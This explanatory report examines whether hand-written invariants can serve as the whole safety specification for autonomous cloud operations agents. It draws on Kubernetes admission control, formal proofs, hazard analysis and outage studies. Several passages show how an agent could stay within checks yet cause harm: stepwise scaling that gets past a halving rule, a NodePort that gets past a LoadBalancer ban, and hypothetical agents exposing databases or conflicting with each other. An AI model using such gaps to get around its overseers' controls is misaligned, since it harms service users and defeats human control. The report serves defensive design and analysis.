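# How Complete Can Hand-Written Invariants Be as the Safety Specification for Autonomous Operations Agents?

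## What operations agents do and how invariants limit them

An operations agent is an AI system that can change a live computer service, for example to repair a fault, without a person performing each step. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the large cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, now offer such agents to their customers. One way to keep an agent from doing damage is a list of invariants, which are conditions on a system's state, or on a change to it, that must always hold and that a program can check. Two examples are "the checkout program must have at least two copies" and "the customer database must not be reachable from the internet". Engineers mostly write invariants by hand. The invariants in force on a system at a given time make up its rule set.

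A safety specification states everything the agent must not do or cause, whether or not it is written as an invariant. An agent can obey every invariant and still take a shop offline. Whether hand-written invariants can serve as the whole specification therefore depends on how often a real outage violates no stated invariant.

### The parts of a running service

A service is one or more programs that answer requests over a network, such as a web shop's checkout or an email system. It runs on servers, which are computers in a data centre. A program on a single server stops when that server stops, so engineers run several identical copies, called replicas, on different servers and spread the requests among them.

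Many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across a group of machines, to start and stop replicas. An engineer gives Kubernetes a record of which program to run and how many copies, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies until what is running matches the record. In Kubernetes, this record is called a deployment, but engineers also use "deployment" to mean putting a new version of a program into service.

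A configuration change alters a program's settings but not its code. It might raise a memory limit or send more traffic to a second data centre. An outage is a period when users cannot get the service, or get it only slowly or with wrong results. After a serious outage, the team usually writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, what caused it and what repairs the team plans.

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) divides the daily work of cloud management into creating, updating and monitoring resources. Engineers do this work through programming libraries, typed commands, files that describe the desired system, or clicks on a web page. All four routes end in calls to the provider's API (the fixed set of requests that its computers accept). Rules are therefore convenient to enforce at the API, because a checkpoint there receives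 every request, whichever route it took and whether a person or a language model composed it.

### What an agent reads and what it changes

When an alarm goes off, the agent starts by reading data about the system. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's account of how Google runs its services with AI, lists the data Google's investigating agents use: logs, monitoring metrics, traces that follow one request from program to program, and a map of which programs depend on which. In some cases these agents also apply the fix.

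Most of an operations agent's work is reading. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. Reads made up 96.9% of its tool calls. One Sunday, it produced a written diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after a 2:33 a.m. alarm. It had read-only access to the cloud accounts and left the decision to the engineer on duty.

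Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can act on a problem as well as diagnose it. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alarm reports high memory use in a program named prod-api. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, that there were no recent deployments, and that a restart fixed the same symptom in the past. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves it, and memory use falls to 42%. Restarting is one of the agent's milder actions. It can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, including commands that change the number of copies of a program, resize machines, alter settings and grant access rights.

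The approval click is optional: Microsoft recommends it for incidents in production (the systems that real users depend on), but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode, where the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Azure SRE Agent has been on general sale since March 2026, according to Reimling's *Hitzefrei for On-Call* (2026), and Microsoft says it has used the agent internally on more than 35,000 incidents in nine months. That count is hard to interpret because Microsoft described the same 35,000 incidents as "mitigated" in March and as "handled autonomously" in April, and never defined the second phrase (FORSMILE, *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」*, 2026).

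Two kinds of limit apply even in autonomous mode. Permissions determine which resources the agent can act on; with the Contributor role on a group of resources, it can manage everything in the group. Microsoft has also written a few rules into the agent by hand. It never runs delete or remove commands, never runs commands on key vaults (stores for passwords and encryption keys), and cannot modify a resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. Banning deletion is an obvious first rule because agents have already destroyed data. But the ban only covers commands with certain names, and an agent can reduce a program to zero copies without a delete command, which has almost the same effect on users as deleting it.

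### From a sentence to a condition

To enforce a rule by machine, somebody has to turn it into a condition on fields that a program can read. The rule on copies is an easy case. In words: every program must run in at least two copies. As a condition:

> for every deployment d: replicas(d) ≥ 2

*Require Multiple Replicas* is a ready-made invariant from the library of Kyverno, a program that checks rules for Kubernetes. Its check is a single line that requires the `replicas` field to be greater than 1.

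Network exposure is harder. In words: the database must not accept connections from the internet. Kubernetes gives a program a network address through a record called a Service, and a Service of the type LoadBalancer makes the cloud provider build an entry point. The monitoring company Datadog warns that this entry point may admit traffic from other networks and the internet, so engineers have to mark it as internal. Kyverno's *Disallow Service Type LoadBalancer* forbids the type altogether:

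> for every service s: type(s) ≠ LoadBalancer

The rule requires that a service not be reachable from the internet, but the condition checks only that it is not of type LoadBalancer, so a service can satisfy the condition and still break the rule. Kyverno's *Disallow NodePort* deals with a second type of Service, NodePort, which opens a port on the host machine to traffic from any source. An engineer can add NodePort to the condition, but only after thinking of it.

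### One request and its checkpoints

Suppose an agent tries to free memory on a machine that is running short by cutting the checkout program from three copies to one. It sends the request to the Kubernetes API server. According to Kubernetes' documentation, the request must pass a series of checks before anything changes. Authentication establishes who is making the request. Authorization establishes whether that identity may do this kind of thing to this object, and the request passes because the agent's role includes scaling the checkout program. Admission control then examines the content of the change, a stage that read-only requests skip. If any admission check rejects the request, the whole request is rejected.

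The invariant belongs in admission control. In the format from Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the two-copy rule is `object.spec.replicas >= 2`, where `object` is the record as the request would leave it. The agent's request sets `replicas` to 1, so the expression is false. The server returns an error that names the policy and the failed expression, and the checkout keeps its three copies. If the agent had asked for two copies, the server would have stored the new record and Kubernetes would have stopped one copy.

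A policy has no effect until an engineer adds a binding, a second record that sets where the policy applies and what happens on a violation. The server refuses the request if the binding is set to Deny, but lets it through with a warning under Warn or a log entry under Audit. Kyverno ships both of the sample rules above in Audit mode, so if a team copies them unchanged, violations are reported but not blocked. A separate setting controls what happens if the expression itself produces an error, and the value Ignore lets the request through. An agent can change the number of copies by editing the deployment record or by sending a separate scale request. Kyverno provides *Restrict Scale* because a check on the record alone does not cover the scale request.

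Network rules can also fail silently. By default, a program in Kubernetes accepts all inbound connections. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* shows how to restrict a database to one port and a short list of callers, but the policy has no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that implements it. Without one, an engineer reading the record would still have no reason to doubt that the database was protected.

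Admission checks on a deployment have another weakness, which correct settings do not cure. The record holds the number of copies that somebody wants, and the number actually working may be lower. Kubernetes handles this with a disruption budget, a minimum that it compares with the copies available at that moment. The server permits a removal only if

> available copies − 1 ≥ minimum

Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes three machines running three copies of an application, at least two of which must stay available. An administrator, or an agent in the same position, empties the first machine to upgrade it, which leaves two copies running. An immediate attempt to empty another machine blocks because the replacement copy is still starting. Once the replacement is running, it shares the second machine with one of the original copies. A new attempt to empty that machine removes one of these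 two copies but fails on the other, because removing both would leave only one copy running.

Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists the server's replies as code 200 for a permitted removal, 429 for one that the budget currently forbids, and 500 for a misconfiguration, such as two budgets on the same copy. If no budget exists, the server always returns 200. Two agents that ask at the same moment cannot both use the last permitted removal because, according to ahmet.im, the server keeps a count of the removals left and lowers it in one indivisible step.

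Even so, the budget applies only to this route. Deleting a copy directly, or deleting the whole deployment, bypasses it. Hardware failures count against the budget, but it cannot prevent them. For such faults, an invariant can at best raise an alarm.

### Rules on states, on actions and on sequences

The two-copy minimum is a rule about states, so a program can check it from the system's state at one moment, without any record of how the system got there.

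A rule on single actions looks at a change. Kubernetes gives a policy both the existing record and the proposed one, so an engineer can forbid any change that removes more than half of a program's copies:

> new replicas ≥ old replicas ÷ 2

Microsoft's ban on delete commands is also a rule on single actions, but it is cruder because it ignores the state of the system.

An agent that respects the halving rule can still take a program from 16 copies to one by making four requests, for 8, 4, 2 and 1 copies, each of which the rule allows. Preventing this requires a rule on sequences of requests, such as one that no program may lose more than half its copies within an hour, and the checkpoint must then store earlier requests. A Kubernetes policy expression can use the old record, the new record and the current request, but it has no history unless another program writes that history into the record,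 which would turn the sequence rule back into a rule on states. The closest thing to a sequence rule in Kyverno's library is probably *Require PodDisruptionBudget*, which admits a deployment only if a disruption budget for it already exists, so the budget must be created first.

Sequences become even harder to handle when several agents work on one system. Li and colleagues describe two agents acting on the same virtual machine (a rented computer simulated in software). Agent A is trying to destroy the machine permanently, while agent B is trying to destroy it and build a new one. If B's destroy request arrives first, A's fails, and A keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement B has just built. If A's request arrives first, B finds the machine gone and builds a new one, which undoes A's work. A rule on individual requests would not prevent this, because each request is proper on its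 own, and neither would a rule on states, because the system is acceptable with or without the machine. Li and colleagues propose a coordinating layer beneath the agents that records what each one is trying to do and holds back conflicting requests.

### Four kinds of outage

An outage in a system with a rule set can happen in four ways, which differ in whether anyone had stated the broken expectation and in what happened to the check. This classification is the report's own.

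- An unenforced rule is an outage in which something broke a stated rule because nothing checked or blocked the action.
- A faulty check is an outage in which something broke a stated rule although the rule's check ran and passed.
- An uncoded expectation is an outage that broke something written in documents or settings that nobody had turned into a checked rule.
- An unstated expectation is an outage that broke something nobody had written down beforehand.

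An outage caused by an unenforced rule or a faulty check violates an invariant that somebody stated, while one caused by an uncoded or unstated expectation does not. The main quantity for judging hand-written rules is the share of real outages that violate no stated invariant. If that share is small, a company can prevent most outages by repairing its enforcement. If it is large, an agent could follow every stated invariant and still cause most of the outages it would have caused without them.

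For example, an imaginary online bookshop has an operations agent that looks after its systems. The shop has three rules: the checkout must have at least two copies, the order database must not be reachable from the internet, and the agent may not delete stored data. The shop has four outages in a year.

In March the agent cut the checkout service to one copy overnight to save money. The engineers had written a policy against this but forgotten its binding, so the server never evaluated or enforced it. The machine running that copy failed, and nobody could pay for twenty minutes.

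In June the agent exposes the database through a NodePort service to run a diagnosis. The check is faulty because it looks only for the type LoadBalancer, so it passes. Login attempts from strangers then overwhelm the database.

In September the agent restarts the page cache at seven in the evening. The staff handbook forbids that before midnight, because an empty cache sends every page request straight to the database. Nobody had turned this rule into a check, so it is an uncoded expectation.

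During a sale in December, the agent raises the storefront from 4 copies to 40. Each new copy loads the entire catalogue when it starts, and 36 copies doing this at once bring down the catalogue program. Nobody had ever started more than five together, and the limit was an unstated expectation that nobody had written down. All three rules hold throughout, as they did in September.

Real cases will be harder to classify. Suppose the 40 copies had instead used up the database's 300 permitted connections. The limit of 300 is written in a settings file, which suggests an uncoded expectation, but the condition that mattered, copies times connections per copy ≤ 300, is not written anywhere, which suggests an unstated one. Someone who counts every setting as a statement will find fewer unstated expectations than someone who requires the condition itself to be written down.

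### Coverage of past and future outages

Coverage is the share of a defined set of outages that a rule set, as it stood before they happened, would have flagged or blocked. The bookshop's three rules covered none of its four outages. With the binding in place and the database check corrected, they would have covered two, or 50%, which is the most that better enforcement could achieve. Adding a check for the handbook's advice on the cache would raise coverage to 75%.

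The set of outages needs a careful definition because the ones on file are a biased sample. Nobody writes a postmortem for an outage that did not happen. Suppose the bookshop's server also refused six requests that year, each of which would have caused an outage. The rules then covered six of the ten dangerous events, or 60%, but the postmortems include only the four that the rules missed, so coverage measured from them is zero. Postmortems are therefore poor evidence of how much good existing rules do, but much better evidence of what those rules miss.

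Measured coverage also depends on whether the outages happened before or after the rules were written. In January the bookshop's engineers repair the two checks, then add a rule on cache restarts and another on how many copies may start at once. The new rule set scores 100% on last year's four outages because the engineers wrote it knowing about them. If the next year brings five new events that would each cause an outage, and the rules stop two, coverage of future outages is 40%. This second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to let an agent run the system unsupervised, and the fair way to estimate it is to freeze the rules at some date and score them on later outages.

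A rule that refuses every change would also score high on coverage, because it would block every outage an agent could cause, but it would block every repair too. A coverage figure therefore means little without a count of the useful requests that the same rules refused. Kyverno's *Check PodDisruptionBudget minAvailable* guards against a small version of this mistake, in which a disruption budget's minimum equals the number of copies. The server may then refuse every removal, so that nobody can empty a machine for routine maintenance.

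## What theory says about the completeness of a list of rules

Take every state a system can be in. The states that satisfy all the invariants form the permitted set, P. The states that harm users, because the service is down or data is leaking, form the hazard set, H. A rule set is complete if the two sets do not overlap:

> P ∩ H = ∅

The imaginary bookshop was in both sets during its December sale, because all three of its rules held while 36 new copies of the storefront overwhelmed the catalogue program. For rules on actions and sequences, the sets contain whole histories of the system, but the condition is the same.

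A P that bans everything would meet this condition, so a useful P must also allow the states where the service works and the steps an agent needs to return to them.

Engineers can write P down, because the rule set defines it. Nobody can write down H. A team has only a list of the hazards somebody thought of, H′, and if its rules exclude everything on that list, they have relative completeness:

> P ∩ H′ = ∅

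A program can often verify relative completeness, but unlisted hazards remain, and no calculation on P and H′ can determine how many there are.

A checker also cannot distinguish cases that look the same in the fields it reads. Running 40 copies of a storefront is harmless if each machine already holds the catalogue data, but dangerous if every copy has to fetch it at start-up. The deployment record shows 40 in both cases, so any condition on that field either allows both or refuses both. Similarly, a check that reads one device at a time cannot separate safe combinations of devices from harmful ones. An engineer can add a field for the missing fact, but only after learning that the fact matters.

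### Proofs that the rules hold

Some recent systems come with a mathematical proof that agents cannot break the rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture called Agentic Redux, in which each agent can read only its own part of the system's state and can only propose changes. A separate program, the meta-agent, can read the whole state. It checks each proposal against a list of declared invariants, then commits or refuses it and logs the decision. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget on its own, but together they come to $105,000, so the meta-agent refuses the later one.

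Sterling proves that if the starting state satisfies the declared invariants, every state the system can reach satisfies them too. The theorem holds whatever the agents propose, even if a model invents facts or an attacker has planted instructions in its input. But it doesn't show that the list of invariants is right, since it would also hold for an empty list, which every state satisfies.

Sterling places poorly specified invariants out of scope and acknowledges that the system will enforce such a rule faithfully and still misbehave in the real world. To find missing rules, Sterling suggests that a human expert follow the system's central object, such as a patient, through its whole life cycle. Under this method, any step that should be impossible but that no invariant blocks gets a new invariant.

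One of Sterling's examples shows how much the expert has to get right. Arizona's AHCCCS health programme limits how many detailed drug tests it pays for according to how long the patient has been abstinent. A patient with more than 90 days of abstinence has a negative detailed test on 23 March, then a quick test on 26 March that detects opioids. The provider orders a second detailed test the same day. The programme will not pay for it, because the relapse has moved the patient into a tier that allows one such test every seven days. An expert who forgot that a relapse changes the tier would get a system that provably applies the wrong limit.

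Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, also tests the checker itself. The central rule in Soni's runtime is that no action reaches the outside world without a single-use token, which a control program issues after approving that action. The checker examined this rule and two related ones over all 291 reachable states of a small model of the runtime. Soni then deliberately broke the model in three ways, and the checker caught every break, finding the route around the control program in four steps.

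Broken models are a good guard against a checker that passes everything, but Soni makes each one by violating a rule already on the list, so they cannot expose a missing rule. The runtime later went through six more releases with its original action rules unchanged, and one of those releases added three capabilities and no new invariant. Soni treats this as evidence for the method, but the result would be the same if the new capabilities had brought hazards for which nobody wrote a rule. Böhme (2018) notes more generally, in a footnote in *STADS*, that formal guarantees hold only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete.

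### What a prohibition cannot require

Even a list that named every harmful action would leave something out. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. They divide requirements into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, if a run σ violates the safety property P, then some finite opening of it is already beyond repair:

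> if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run. "The checkout never has fewer than two copies" is a safety property, because once the count falls to one, no later event can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite opening α can still turn out well:

> for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

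"Every order eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. However long the customer has waited, the answer may still come.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P. It consists of the runs whose every finite opening can be extended to a run in P. Let L contain the runs in P and all the runs outside P̄. The intersection of P̄ and L is then P. L is a liveness property because every finite opening has a continuation in L. If the opening has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside P̄ and therefore in L.

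Prohibitions therefore supply at most half of a full specification. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety property can never require something to happen eventually. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) concludes that, in practice, a system can satisfy every safety property by doing nothing.

Suppose a bad memory setting crashes all three copies of the bookshop's checkout, and the agent reads the alarm but does nothing. It has not deleted, exposed or reduced anything, and the deployment record still specifies three copies, so the agent has broken no rule on its conduct, even though nobody can pay. An invariant on the number of working copies could only raise another alarm like the one the agent read and did not act on.

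A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The agent must eventually respond" is a liveness property, but "within five minutes of a checkout failure, the agent must restore the service or call an engineer" is a safety property, because a program can detect at the end of the fifth minute that the agent has broken it. Computer Things classes all such time limits as safety properties. Admission control still cannot enforce this rule, because there is no request to refuse, so another program has to watch the clock and call the engineer itself.

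Some ordinary expectations fit neither class. Computer Things gives the example of a phone that it should always be possible to turn off, even if the owner never does. Similarly, an operations team expects that it should always be possible to return to the previous version of a program. This expectation concerns runs that could happen, so observing the actual run cannot show whether it holds. An agent that clears disk space by deleting the old version's files breaks the expectation while the service still runs normally, and the outage comes weeks later, when the new version fails. Engineers can require that the old files exist, and a program can check this, but the files are not much use if the database format has changed in the meantime.

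### Accidents in which no part fails

If completeness depends on the list of hazards, it also depends on how people draw up that list. They traditionally ask which components might fail and what would follow. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this method misses a growing share of accidents, in which every component works as designed and the harm comes from how the components interact.

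One of Leveson's cases is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets. The procedure was to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and produced gas. A protection system then closed the outlet to the flare (the stack that burns off waste gas) to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. The protection system and the relief valves had worked as designed.

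Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The original tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. The bookshop's December outage was a smaller failure of the same kind. The storefront copies loaded the catalogue as their programmers intended, the catalogue program answered as many requests as it could, and neither had a fault that an engineer could have found by examining it in isolation.

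In Leveson's model, safety consists of enforcing constraints on the behaviour of the whole system, such as a maximum pressure in the reactor, and an accident is a violation of one of them. Each controller, human or automatic, acts on its own picture of the system and does harm when that picture is wrong or out of date. An operations agent assembles its picture from metrics that may be several minutes old. Leveson traces most software-related losses to flawed requirements. In these cases the software did exactly what its developers intended, but they had assumed something false about the system it controlled or had left some of that system's states unhandled.

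In 1991, Matthew Jaffe, Leveson and two colleagues published criteria for judging whether the requirements for control software are complete. They describe the software as a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive. For every state, the requirements must define a response to every possible input, and to an expected input not arriving on time. For an operations agent, these criteria would catch a specification that covers high and normal memory use but not the case in which the measurements stop arriving.

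A program can apply much of this test, but only to the inputs and states that engineers have declared. At Moerdijk, the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed in it. Requirements that specified a response to every reading from every installed sensor would still have passed the test.

### Structured analysis against a list from memory

The natural reply is that engineers do not have to rely on whatever comes to mind. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method that Leveson built on her accident model, gives them a procedure. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, draw the controllers and the commands that pass between them, ask how each command could be unsafe, and then look for the causes. A command can go wrong in four ways, which for the bookshop agent's command to add storefront copies might look like this:

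- The agent does not give the command, and the sale's traffic overwhelms the storefront.
- It gives the command when the catalogue program cannot supply that many new copies.
- It gives the command too late, when the programs that the storefront depends on are already at their limits.
- It stops adding copies too soon, or keeps adding them after the traffic has fallen.

The second line describes the December outage. Anyone following the procedure has to ask when adding copies could be dangerous. A person writing rules from memory may well skip that question, because adding copies looks safe. Answering it still takes someone who knows that each copy loads the whole catalogue. Leveson counts the hazard analysts' mistaken understanding of the plant among the important causes of the accident at Moerdijk.

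In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes by itself. FMEA (failure mode and effect analysis), which examines how each component could fail, found 21 hazards, and STPA found 22. They had 13 in common, so there were 30 distinct hazards, of which FMEA missed nine and STPA missed eight. The *STPA Primer* describes the causes that STPA identifies as a superset of those from other techniques, but on this system, at least, the hazards STPA found were not a superset of those FMEA found.

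The overlap also allows a rough guess at what both methods missed. If two searches are independent and all hazards are equally easy to find, the total is about

> 21 × 22 ÷ 13 ≈ 35.5

which would leave five or six hazards that neither method found. This is the capture–recapture estimate, which ecologists use for counting animals and software engineers have borrowed for counting faults. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious to any method, and these inflate the overlap. Matching hazards between the two lists also took judgement, since some of STPA's were more abstract and corresponded to two of FMEA's.

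Leveson reports a comparison at a fertilizer plant that favours STPA more clearly. Before the plant opened, an expert team used HAZOP, in which analysts consider what would follow if each flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its design value. The team recommended 436 actions, but the list was incomplete because they did not identify that a valve supplying seal gas had to close when one part of the plant shut down. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half the people and less than half the time anticipated the cause without knowing about the fire. The comparison covers only one plant and one incident, and Leveson created STPA.

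Both comparisons test one structured method against another, so neither measures how much such a method improves on engineers listing the dangers they happen to remember, which is probably how most rule sets for operations agents are written. There is very likely some improvement, but a team that has carefully done one structured analysis should still expect a second, different one to find more hazards.

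### The side-effects problem

AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when specifying objectives instead of rules. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, contains the best-known statement of the problem of negative side effects. In its example, a robot rewarded for cleaning quickly knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster and its objective doesn't penalize the damage. Amodei and his colleagues asked how to prevent such damage without specifying by hand everything the robot should not disturb.

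One proposal in the paper was to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings. If the penalty is measured against the starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including those that other people make. The penalty works better when measured against what would have happened had the robot stayed passive. But if an operations agent stays passive during an outage, the shop stays broken, so a successful repair counts as a very large change. The designer then has to write another list, of the changes that count as harm. No-regression rules, which forbid changes that leave the service measurably worse, shorten that list to the things a team measures.

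### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

None of this gives the size of the gap. There is a way to estimate it without naming the missing hazards, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from Turing's work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War. Suppose a company has N incidents on file, sorted into kinds, and that n₁ of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet on file is

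> n₁ ÷ N

Removing incidents from the file one at a time illustrates the idea. A removed incident would have been new to someone who had read only the others exactly when it was the only one of its kind. This is true for n₁ of the N removals.

The derivation assumes that each incident is of kind i with some fixed probability pᵢ, independently of the rest. Kind i then turns up exactly once among N incidents with probability N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding over all kinds and dividing by N gives the average value of the estimate:

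> E[n₁] ÷ N = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Kind i is absent from the file with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The chance U that the next incident belongs to an absent kind is therefore, on average,

> E[U] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The two sums differ by one factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds. Because the factor is below 1, the estimate is slightly too high on average.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the estimate as a guide to when software is ready for release. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a true value of 27.7%. It is an upper bound only on average, and it fell below the true value in 47% of the simulated samples of that size.

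Suppose a cloud company has 200 incidents on file, 70 of them the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 70 ÷ 200, or 35%. If the company wrote a perfect rule for every kind on file, it should expect those rules to catch only about 65% of the dangerous events immediately ahead. According to Böhme, the mean squared error of the estimate is below 1 ÷ N, which for 200 incidents puts the typical error below about seven percentage points. For the bookshop, whose four incidents were all different, the estimate is 100%, but the typical error could be as much as 50 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

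Rules broader than the incidents that prompted them can do better than 65%. For example, a rule requiring at least two copies on separate machines protects a shop against a failed disk, a failed power supply and probably some faults no one has seen yet.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If the company sorts the same 200 incidents by exact technical cause, perhaps 150 are unique, and the estimate rises to 75%. If it uses ten broad headings such as "configuration change", no incident is unique and the estimate is zero. To judge a rule set, it makes sense to group two incidents together if one workable rule would have stopped both. Deciding this takes judgement, so two engineers will not sort the incidents identically.

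Böhme brought the estimate into software testing, where the conditions for it are much better. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Böhme treats each input as a sampled animal and its path through the code as the animal's species. In one trial, a week of fuzzing an image library generated 973 million inputs, which took 5,392 distinct paths and caused no crashes. The fuzzer could reach an estimated 5,408 paths in total. If the fuzzer has found no error so far, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is also an upper estimate of the chance that it exposes an error. Even here, the estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate and errors that the accompanying analysis can detect.

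Böhme's method needs the probabilities of the kinds to stay roughly constant. The fuzzer in the trial adapted to its own discoveries, and the probabilities changed early on. After ten minutes, it had executed 70.5% of the image library's statements. A related formula from ecology predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%.

Live services are a harder case because engineers change them all the time. A new program or dependency brings kinds of incident that could not have occurred while the file was growing, so the estimate is too low. Clustering also lowers the estimate, because one fault can cause the same outage five times in a week and fill the file with repeats. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when successive observations depend strongly on each other, the error need not shrink, however many observations there are.

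Reporting habits probably have the opposite effect, making incidents look more unusual than they are. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their method on simulated data because public defect archives are unsuitable. People file most defects only once, however many users meet them, and an archive that spans many releases mixes several populations. Postmortems probably undercount repeats too, because a team that has already written up an outage has little reason to write it up again when it recurs.

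Blocking known kinds of incident raises the share of incidents that are new kinds. Suppose the company with 200 incidents a year blocks every known kind and nothing else changes. About 70 incidents remain in the next year, nearly all of them new kinds, so the share of new kinds rises from 35% to almost 100% while the number of incidents falls by about two thirds. A high share of new kinds can therefore be a sign of good rules, and anyone who quotes it should also give the number of incidents.

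Handing operations to an agent changes the probabilities. An engineer might restart a cache twice a month, while an agent might do it twice an hour, at times when no engineer would. Incidents of kinds too rare to appear in the file could become common within days, and an estimate based on the years when people ran the system would not predict this.

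## What collections of postmortems show about the causes of outages

Several research groups have sorted hundreds of postmortems and bug reports by cause. These collections are the best available evidence on what breaks in real services, but they cannot show how many outages violate no stated invariant. Hardly any report lists the rules in force when the outage began, and researchers assign the causes afterwards from whatever the engineers chose to write down. The collections also leave out the outages that rules prevented.

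A collection of postmortems can still give a lower limit on the share of outages that broke no stated invariant. If no simple rule could have expressed the cause of an outage, nobody can have stated such a rule, so the outage counts towards that share. A simple rule here means a condition on a setting, a change or a measured quantity such as free disk space. "The service must be up" does not count, because every outage breaks it. For example, if engineers with full hindsight could have written simple rules against at most 40% of the outages in a collection, at least 60% broke no stated invariant. The actual share is probably higher, because engineers do not write every rule they could.

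### Missing causes and different labels

Many outage reports give no cause. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) collected 597 unplanned outages of 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Dropbox, from 2009 to 2015. They searched the web for each service in each month, read the first 30 results of each search, and gathered 1,247 news stories and public postmortems. They found causes for 242 of the outages but not for the other 355, so the missing causes could move any overall percentage by up to 59 percentage points.

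An earlier survey, *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2013), also lacked explanations for some outages. It found 112 outages at Amazon, Rackspace, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce between 2007 and 2012, but explanations for only 78. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, unlike cars, which public bodies evaluate. Providers therefore largely decide for themselves how much to explain.

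When reports do give a cause, the label depends on the researcher. Human mistakes account for more than a fifth of the outages in the 2013 survey but only 4% of the causes in Gunawi and colleagues' collection, although the two periods overlap by four years. Much of the gap probably comes from the labels. The 2013 survey counts a wrong setting as a human mistake. Gunawi and colleagues have a separate configuration label, and they use only that label if a report blames "a configuration problem" without mentioning a person. Estimates of how many outages a rule on operators' commands might stop would therefore differ greatly between the two sources.

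Companies' internal collections have more detail, but they leave things out too. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed all 103 postmortems that Google wrote about its networks over two years. Google does not write a second postmortem when a failure recurs, so the collection undercounts frequent failures. A rule against one of these failures would prevent more outages than the failure's share of the collection suggests.

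### Failures that raise no alarm

*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) did record whether anyone had written down the expectation that each failure violated. It studied silent failures, in which a program keeps running and reports no error but violates one of its guarantees. The study covered nine widely used systems that spread data or work over many machines, including the databases Cassandra and MongoDB, the file system HDFS, and ZooKeeper, which other programs use to coordinate.

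A program can leave a temporary record in ZooKeeper to show that it is running. According to the documentation, ZooKeeper deletes the record once the program's session ends. In one production failure, a program that read messages from Kafka (a system for passing messages between programs) crashed, but its record remained. Other programs found the record and kept trying to connect to the crashed program. ZooKeeper showed no sign of a problem.

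The issue trackers of the nine systems held 38,786 tickets. Lou and colleagues drew 1,922 at random and judged that 747 described potential production failures. After they removed crashes and other failures with a clear error signal, 268 silent failures remained. They studied 109 of these in depth, preferring the ones with enough information. Several people examined each case until they agreed.

Silent failures made up an average of 39% of the sampled failures per system, ranging from 20% in MongoDB to 57% in Elasticsearch. Pooling the tickets from all systems gives 36% (268 of 747). Both figures are approximate, because Lou and colleagues drew extra tickets from systems where silent failures were scarce. The true share is probably higher, since somebody has to notice a silent failure before reporting it. In all 34 cases where users described how they noticed the failure, they had seen a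 side effect, such as an error in another request or a strange log entry.

Lou and colleagues then traced where each of the 109 broken promises came from:

- 53% came from the documentation of functions that other programs call.
- 24% came from documentation of the system's internal behaviour.
- 10% came from a setting that the user had chosen.
- 13% were implicit, meaning that users expected the behaviour but nobody had defined it.

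87% of the failures broke an explicit rule. An example of the other 13% comes from HBase, a database that divides its tables into regions and assigns each region to a server. One server was running a region while the central register listed it under another server. Any engineer would expect the register to match where the region was running, but nobody had written that down.

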